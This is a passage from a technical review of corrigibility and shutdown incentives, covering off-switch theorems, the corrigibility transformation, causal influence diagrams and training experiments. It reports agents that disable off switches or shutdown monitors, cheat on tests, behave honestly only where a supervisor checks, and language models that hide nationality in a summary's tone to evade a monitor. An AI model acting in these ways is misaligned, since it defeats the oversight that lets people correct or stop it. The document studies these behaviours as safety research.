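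Nayebi studies a version of the off-switch game in which the agent and the human may each know things the other doesn't. The agent can carry out a proposed action at once, which disables the switch; wait for the human to allow the action or switch the agent off; or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights every optimal policy waits, never lies and minimizes side effects. He takes this to establish obedience. For vigilance and caution, he adds the same assumptions as Carey and Everitt and applies their Proposition 6 to conclude that the human's expected utility is not negative.

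The agent in this result is obedient partly by definition. Nayebi's set of "off" states includes every state that follows when the agent waits and the human says "off". If someone had removed the factory's switch wire and the machines kept running after such an exchange, the model would still count this as a shutdown. The switch therefore always works in the model, and the score for keeping it usable never changes. Defining the "off" states independently of this exchange could repair the model, but the score would still penalise any change in the chance that the switch works, so an agent would lose as much by mending a broken wire as by breaking a working one.

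The truthfulness score does not ensure vigilance either. The agent gets full marks if everything it says is true, and it is allowed to stay silent. It could leave four out of five faults unmentioned and still score perfectly, so Nayebi has to assume that the human asks for a stop when needed.

He also extends the result to many rounds, with agents that create other agents and pass their five scores on to them. Here the guarantee is approximate, and it bounds the chance of a failure in terms of how accurately the agent has learned the scores and how well it plans. But the conditions are extremely restrictive, so the theorem is of little use for an agent that plans ahead. Let γ be the weight that the agent puts on the next round relative to the present one. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted scores' maximum sizes. One of the margins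 is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is always more than four times that weight, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The bound also multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term for each round. With γ below 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds.

Nayebi's caution condition also means something different over many rounds. It depends on the value of shutting down before the agent has done anything. The agent that connects the town's heating to the factory would pass, because stopping was harmless when it began. Only the score for avoiding irreversible effects discourages it from making that connection.

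### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an ordinary goal and turns it into one that accepts shutdown and other changes. The construction has three parts:

1. Give the agent the option of refusing any request at no cost.
2. Score each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all requests, whether or not it does refuse.
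3. Add a small bonus δ for accepting requests.

The agent receives this score as soon as it has chosen an action, and its objective includes nothing that happens later. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can make a detour to a button that disables such requests. The detour only wastes time, because the agent could refuse a request anyway. Accepting a request earns it the same score as refusing, plus the bonus, so it goes straight across the tile and accepts any request.

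Hudson says that the method addresses obedience, and that designers can deal with vigilance and caution through the original goal. Applied to the factory, however, it delivers only part of obedience. An agent that refused every request would keep the machines running, so the scores are:

    maintain and accept requests:   9 + δ
    strip and accept requests:     10 + δ
    distract and accept requests:   8 + δ

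The agent strips the wire and then accepts a request that it can no longer carry out. Until a request comes, it behaves like an agent that expects never to stop, much as it would under utility indifference. Hudson notes that disrupting the channel for requests must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, but here the agent gains from it. A separate version of the method penalises actions that create other, uncooperative agents, assuming that the designers know which actions those are.

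The method improves on the 2015 rule in one respect. A utility-indifferent agent installs the device that sends a shutdown request exactly when the agent's prospects are bad. Hudson's agent compares how well it would do with and without the device if it refused all requests. It would score 7 with the device and 8 without it, so it does not install it.

It remains vulnerable to the backup-switch problem that Taylor described. If the operator cuts the mains whenever the agent refuses a request, refusing lowers the agent's utility. Maintenance then scores 4.5 and distraction 7.2 before the bonus, so the agent goes back to distracting the operator. The guarantee depends on people letting a refusal stand, and it is hard to promise that an operator will do so when a dangerous machine ignores their request.

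Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they learned that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% with the transformed one. They went on cheating in about nine cases out of ten. The transformed goal made them accept shutdown but did not improve the original goal, which Hudson relies on for vigilance and caution.

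### An agent that wants to stop

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a theorem for a different design, in which the AI's only goal is to be shut down. The AI sits in an inner box within an outer one, and it can press its own shutdown button once it can break out of the inner box. The hope is that it will press the button before it can do anything dangerous. This is closer to shutdown alignment than to obedience, because the AI is supposed to stop at the right moment without an operator having to notice anything.

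Relying on a shutdown request to protect people means relying on four assumptions instead of vigilance. The designers must have anticipated every dangerous capability when they built the inner box, so that escaping from it is always easier than doing harm. The AI's capabilities must not jump past the warning stage. The AI must press the button as soon as it can. And people must treat the shutdown as a warning, since they might otherwise push ahead with a more capable system.

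## Applying the tests to trained systems

The factory example specified every arrow and number in the diagram. An analyst studying a trained system has to find these out, and also decide which part of the system counts as the agent and what its training actually optimised. Carey notes that only a handful of projects have used incentive concepts in practical experiments, and suggests that the lack of this information is one reason.

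### What the arrows leave open

The graphical criteria are useful to an analyst who knows the diagram's arrows but not the numerical parameters behind them. An analyst with plenty of experimental data can sometimes calculate the property of interest directly, and so may not need the criteria.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and nobody has established how often a possible incentive is present. Carey thinks one might prove that it almost always is, since a similar result holds for d-separation. If the arrows leave two variables connected, the variables are statistically dependent for almost all choices of the model's parameters. Such a theorem would help little with utility indifference, because its designers choose the compensation f specifically so that the payoffs cancel out.

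The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is. Suppose the factory's agent can't reach the switch wire, and the designers set the compensation for maintenance 0.01 units too low. The agent maintains the factory and expects 8.995 units. It would expect 8.999 if requests were as rare as they are when the operator is distracted, so it has a control incentive on the request worth 0.004 units. The difference was 3.2 units for the agent with no compensation. Both agents have the same diagram, but only the one without compensation will distract its operator.

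The criteria also treat the operator as part of the environment and assume nothing about how the operator will behave. Carey points out that modelling other people as agents with their own goals could rule out some incentives that a single-agent diagram allows. It could also reveal new ones. An operator who learns the agent's policy can react to it, and the original diagram has no arrow for that influence.

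### Several decisions

Everitt and colleagues considered a single decision adequate for supervised learning, for one-off choices such as picking an advertisement, and for reinforcement learning if the decision is the choice of a whole policy. Treating the policy as the decision doesn't work for the response test, because the agent has its policy before the operator makes the request.

When one tests a single decision by fixing the rules for the others, the answer can depend on those rules, so Carey defines four versions of each incentive:

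| Version | The incentive is present when the other decisions follow |
|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | any policy whatever |
| A-optimal | any optimal policy |
| E-optimal | at least one optimal policy |
| E-pre-optimal | at least one policy |

An incentive that meets the condition in one row also meets those in the rows below it.

Carey's example is a combination lock that opens only if both digits are 9. The agent sets one digit and then the other, and earns 1 if the lock opens. If the first digit is 9, the agent has a control incentive on the second, because only another 9 will open the lock. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so the agent has no such incentive. Every optimal policy starts with a 9, so the incentive is A-optimal but not A-pre-optimal.

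Similarly, the uncompensated agent has an incentive to keep its switch wire if it will later stop when asked, which is the optimal rule. It has no such incentive if it will keep running whatever the operator says, because the wire then makes no difference to its reward.

This can matter during training, when the later rule may still be bad. Suppose the agent can't distract anyone and currently ignores all requests. Maintenance then earns 2.5 and stripping earns 3.0, so the agent learns to strip the wire. From then on, it earns 3.0 however it responds to a request, so it can no longer learn to obey from the rewards. Maintaining the factory and obeying would earn 4.5, but a learner that improves one decision at a time may never discover this.

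If there is no relevant path when the other decisions are treated as chance nodes, none of the four versions of the incentive can be present. This is because fixing the rule for a decision is equivalent to giving a chance node a function, and the criterion holds for every function. If there is a path, only the weakest version is certain to be possible, because good choices at the other decisions may remove an incentive that the diagram allows.

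The factory's twelve policies fit in one table, but larger models need software. PyCID, which James Fox and colleagues released in 2021, is an open-source Python implementation of causal influence diagrams. It analyses the model it is given, so it can't detect that an analyst has left out the switch wire.

### Which part is the agent?

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method. The system estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation, then picks the action with the highest estimate. Carey uses an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano to show that a Q-learning system has a control incentive in one diagram and none in another.

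In the first diagram, the whole system is the agent. Its action affects the next state of the world, and that state affects the reward:

    D → next state → R

This path makes a control incentive on the next state possible. In the second diagram, the agent is only the part of the program that looks up the estimates and picks the highest. Its utility is the estimate itself, which depends on the current state and the action:

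    D → estimated reward
    D → next state

No path now leads through the next state to the agent's utility, so the agent can have no control incentive on that state. Its effect on the next state has become a side effect, although the program and its behaviour are the same.

If a Q-learner trained in the original factory without compensation, and always obeyed requests, its estimates would approach 4.5 for maintenance, 3.0 for stripping and 7.2 for distraction. An analyst could find no control incentive on the request by treating only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent. But the estimate for distraction is 7.2 only because distraction prevents requests, so the influence on the operator is as finely tuned to the reward as before.

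An impact incentive is possible in both diagrams, so there is reason to check for one as well. Carey also mentions a method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that identifies which variables are decisions by examining how the system adapts to changes. This method, too, requires the modeller to choose which variables count as mechanisms and which as ordinary physical quantities.

### Comparing worlds that can't both happen

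The definitions of response, control and impact incentives all rely on counterfactuals, so experiments alone may not reveal how strong an incentive is.

In the factory example, suppose nobody can see the operator's die. An experimenter who watches for many days will find that the operator asks for a stop on 50% of days under maintenance and 10% of days under distraction. In the original model, distraction changes the request in 40% of cases. If the distracted operator asked on a roll of 10 instead of 1, the observed percentages would be the same, but distraction would change the request in 60% of cases, preventing it on rolls 1 to 5 and causing it on a roll of 10.

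No experiment can distinguish these two models, because nobody can run the same day twice. But the size of the impact penalty the designers need depends on which model is correct. If distraction raises output to 11, a causally indifferent agent returns to maintenance when the penalty exceeds 5 units in the first model and 3.33 in the second.

The size of the control incentive is easier to measure in the factory. An experimenter could let the agent distract the operator but replace the real requests with random ones on half of all days. The agent would then earn 4.0 on average, the figure the definition requires. This works only because the die affects nothing except the request. If distraction lowered the operator's attention, which affects both requests and output, random requests would break the link between the two. The experimenter would then need to know how attentive the same operator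 would have been without the distraction.

Extra assumptions can sometimes make it possible to estimate counterfactual behaviour. Carey cites work on recommender systems by Carroll and colleagues, which shows that under certain assumptions one can infer users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour. One can then estimate what they would have clicked on had their opinions stayed the same.

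### When a supervisor overrides the agent

Even an analyst with a perfect diagram of the environment can mispredict a trained agent, because learning algorithms differ in what they optimise. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose supervisor sometimes replaces the action they choose with another. They compared four algorithms:

- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn more.
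- Q-learning values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next, as though nobody would override that next action.
- Virtual Sarsa does the same with the next action that its policy would choose.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that really takes place, so its estimates include future overrides.

In the first experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. One time in ten, it ends up in the other place. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward to get 1 more. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3.

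Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and each reached the same policy every time. The last column follows from the rules, without discounting later rewards:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | cheats | cheats | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | cheats | cheats | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | cheats | cheats | 0.6 |
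| Evolution strategies | reality | honest | cheats | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and was honest everywhere would have an expected reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable of the four despite their low rewards, because they cheat openly, which alerts the supervisor to the flaw.

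A second experiment used a small grid world in which a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. After 100 million steps, with 15 runs per algorithm, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies had learned to disable the switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa had not, although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa sometimes fluctuated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone.

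All four algorithms faced the same environment and rewards, but they differ in the diagram each in effect optimises. The diagram for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa contains no overrides, so it gives them no incentive to avoid any. This resembles utility indifference, under which an agent acts as if no shutdown request will come, and it has a similar drawback. In a third experiment, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored its effect on their later actions, while the other two algorithms avoided it.

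Q-learning ignores the effect of the whisky because it learns from the action that takes place rather than the one it chose. If the designers recorded the chosen action instead, the random moves would look like part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, recording an interrupted agent's chosen actions could teach it to disable its off switch.

### Experiments on language models

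Most trained systems have objectives that nobody can write down. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proposes a test of intent that doesn't require knowing the objective. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system still acts the same way. If it changes its behaviour, it was acting at least partly to bring that outcome about. The paper proves that this test agrees with its belief-based definition of intent if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

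If requests in the original factory were guaranteed to be as rare as they are when the operator is distracted, the agent with no compensation would stop distracting the operator and strip the wire instead, because stripping would yield 8.6 and distraction 7.2. This change would show that the agent had distracted the operator to prevent requests. An indifferent agent that distracts the operator for an output of 11 would keep distracting the operator under the same guarantee.

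The paper applies the test to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by editing its prompts. A user who thinks they are having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 tells them to call for help and not to treat themselves. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. By this test, its first answer was intended to get the user medical help. In another example, GPT-4 has the goal of making a user say "banana". It stops hinting once the user says it, but continues if the user says "apple".

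These are single transcripts, so they don't show how often GPT-4 behaves this way, and someone has to judge whether two replies differ meaningfully. The test can also mislead. In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The paper suggests that the extra sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm. A prompt telling a model that its operator won't request a shutdown could have similar side effects, for example by making the model treat the prompt as a test.

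*MONA* tested whether removing an incentive changes what a language model learns. Its researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash models to summarise invented loan applications and then accept or reject them based only on the summary. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The models learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when trained with MONA, which doesn't reward the summary for the later decision.

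To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary models then performed much worse, while the MONA models were unaffected. This directly tests whether a policy responds to a variable. The test is possible because researchers can give a model the same application twice with a single change, but they can't rerun an operator's day that way. However, it measures the response of one trained policy, and a response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond.

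The researchers also scored each summary by having a frozen copy of a model make the decision and checking the outcome. The models then learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, even though each step still counted only its own score. As with the Q-learner, a score that looks immediate can reflect later events if it comes from real outcomes.

Another result suggests that incentives don't fully determine how trained models behave. The researchers accidentally rewarded the models in one experiment for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary models still didn't mention it and kept hiding it in the tone. The researchers think this is because the models already tended not to mention nationality before training. An analysis of optimal policies would have predicted that the models would state it.

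Shutdown compliance tests, which check whether a model stops when told to, can detect a response to the request. They can reveal an incentive to control the request or to keep the shutdown channel working only if the model also has a chance to influence the operator or damage the channel beforehand.

### Does a capable agent contain its own causal model?

If analysts could extract the diagram from the agent, they might not have to draw it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. Optimal decisions determine the arrows and probabilities for everything that affects the agent's utility, except in finely tuned cases. Slightly worse decisions determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to how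 far the decisions fall short of optimal.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent must decide whether to run a machine, with the same payoffs as in the fault-sensor example, so it should stop the machine if the chance of a fault is above about 69%. The analyst wants to know whether overheating causes faults. They can tell the agent about changes to the machine but can't look inside the agent or the machine.

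1. The analyst says that the machine will be hot, except for some chance that an engineer has removed any fault. If the agent switches from stopping to running when that chance reaches 23%, it must put the chance of a fault in a hot machine at 90%.
2. The analyst then says that someone will force the machine to be either hot or cool, with given probabilities. If the agent switches when the chance of "cool" reaches 26%, it must put the chance of a fault in a cool machine at 10%.

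If heat had no effect on faults, the second set of probabilities would not change the agent's decision. Richens and Everitt tested their method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and measured how its errors varied with the quality of the agent's decisions.

These theorems don't cover shutdown problems, because they assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. In a shutdown problem, the first action affects the request by definition. Richens and Everitt expect that one can drop this assumption, which mainly simplifies the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where "mediation" means that the decision affects utility through the environment.

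Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. If an agent can achieve goals with up to n steps, and fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent, one can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For a true probability P, the error is at most

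    √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 51 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 14 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50%, and at most 2.8 points for one with a probability of 1%. The second bound is almost three times the probability itself, so an analyst could be unable to tell whether the agent has learned that its switch wire fails 1% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true of an agent that can't restart itself after a shutdown. Nor does it extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer anything useful about the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. Short-sighted training may therefore remove both an incentive to control later states and the guarantee that the agent contains a model of them.

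Carey has several reservations about relying on the agent's own model. Real AI systems can't respond well to every possible change in their environment, so they don't always have the causal model described in the 2024 theorem. Even if they do, it may be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it. He recommends testing whether advanced systems contain causal models, as researchers have done with networks that play chess and Othello. In the Othello work, changing a network's internal picture of the board changed which moves it predicted.

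Extracting a model from an agent's choices also requires the agent to choose in a test as it would in reality. In Langlois and Everitt's first experiment, the agent trained with evolution strategies behaved differently in the simulation because it got more reward that way.

Carey's last reservation is that the 2024 theorem yields only a model of what happens under interventions, whereas incentives depend on counterfactuals. An agent has less reason to know about combinations of events that can never occur together. A perfect model of the factory's interventions would give the rate of requests under maintenance and distraction, but it would not determine whether distraction changes 40% or 60% of the operator's requests.
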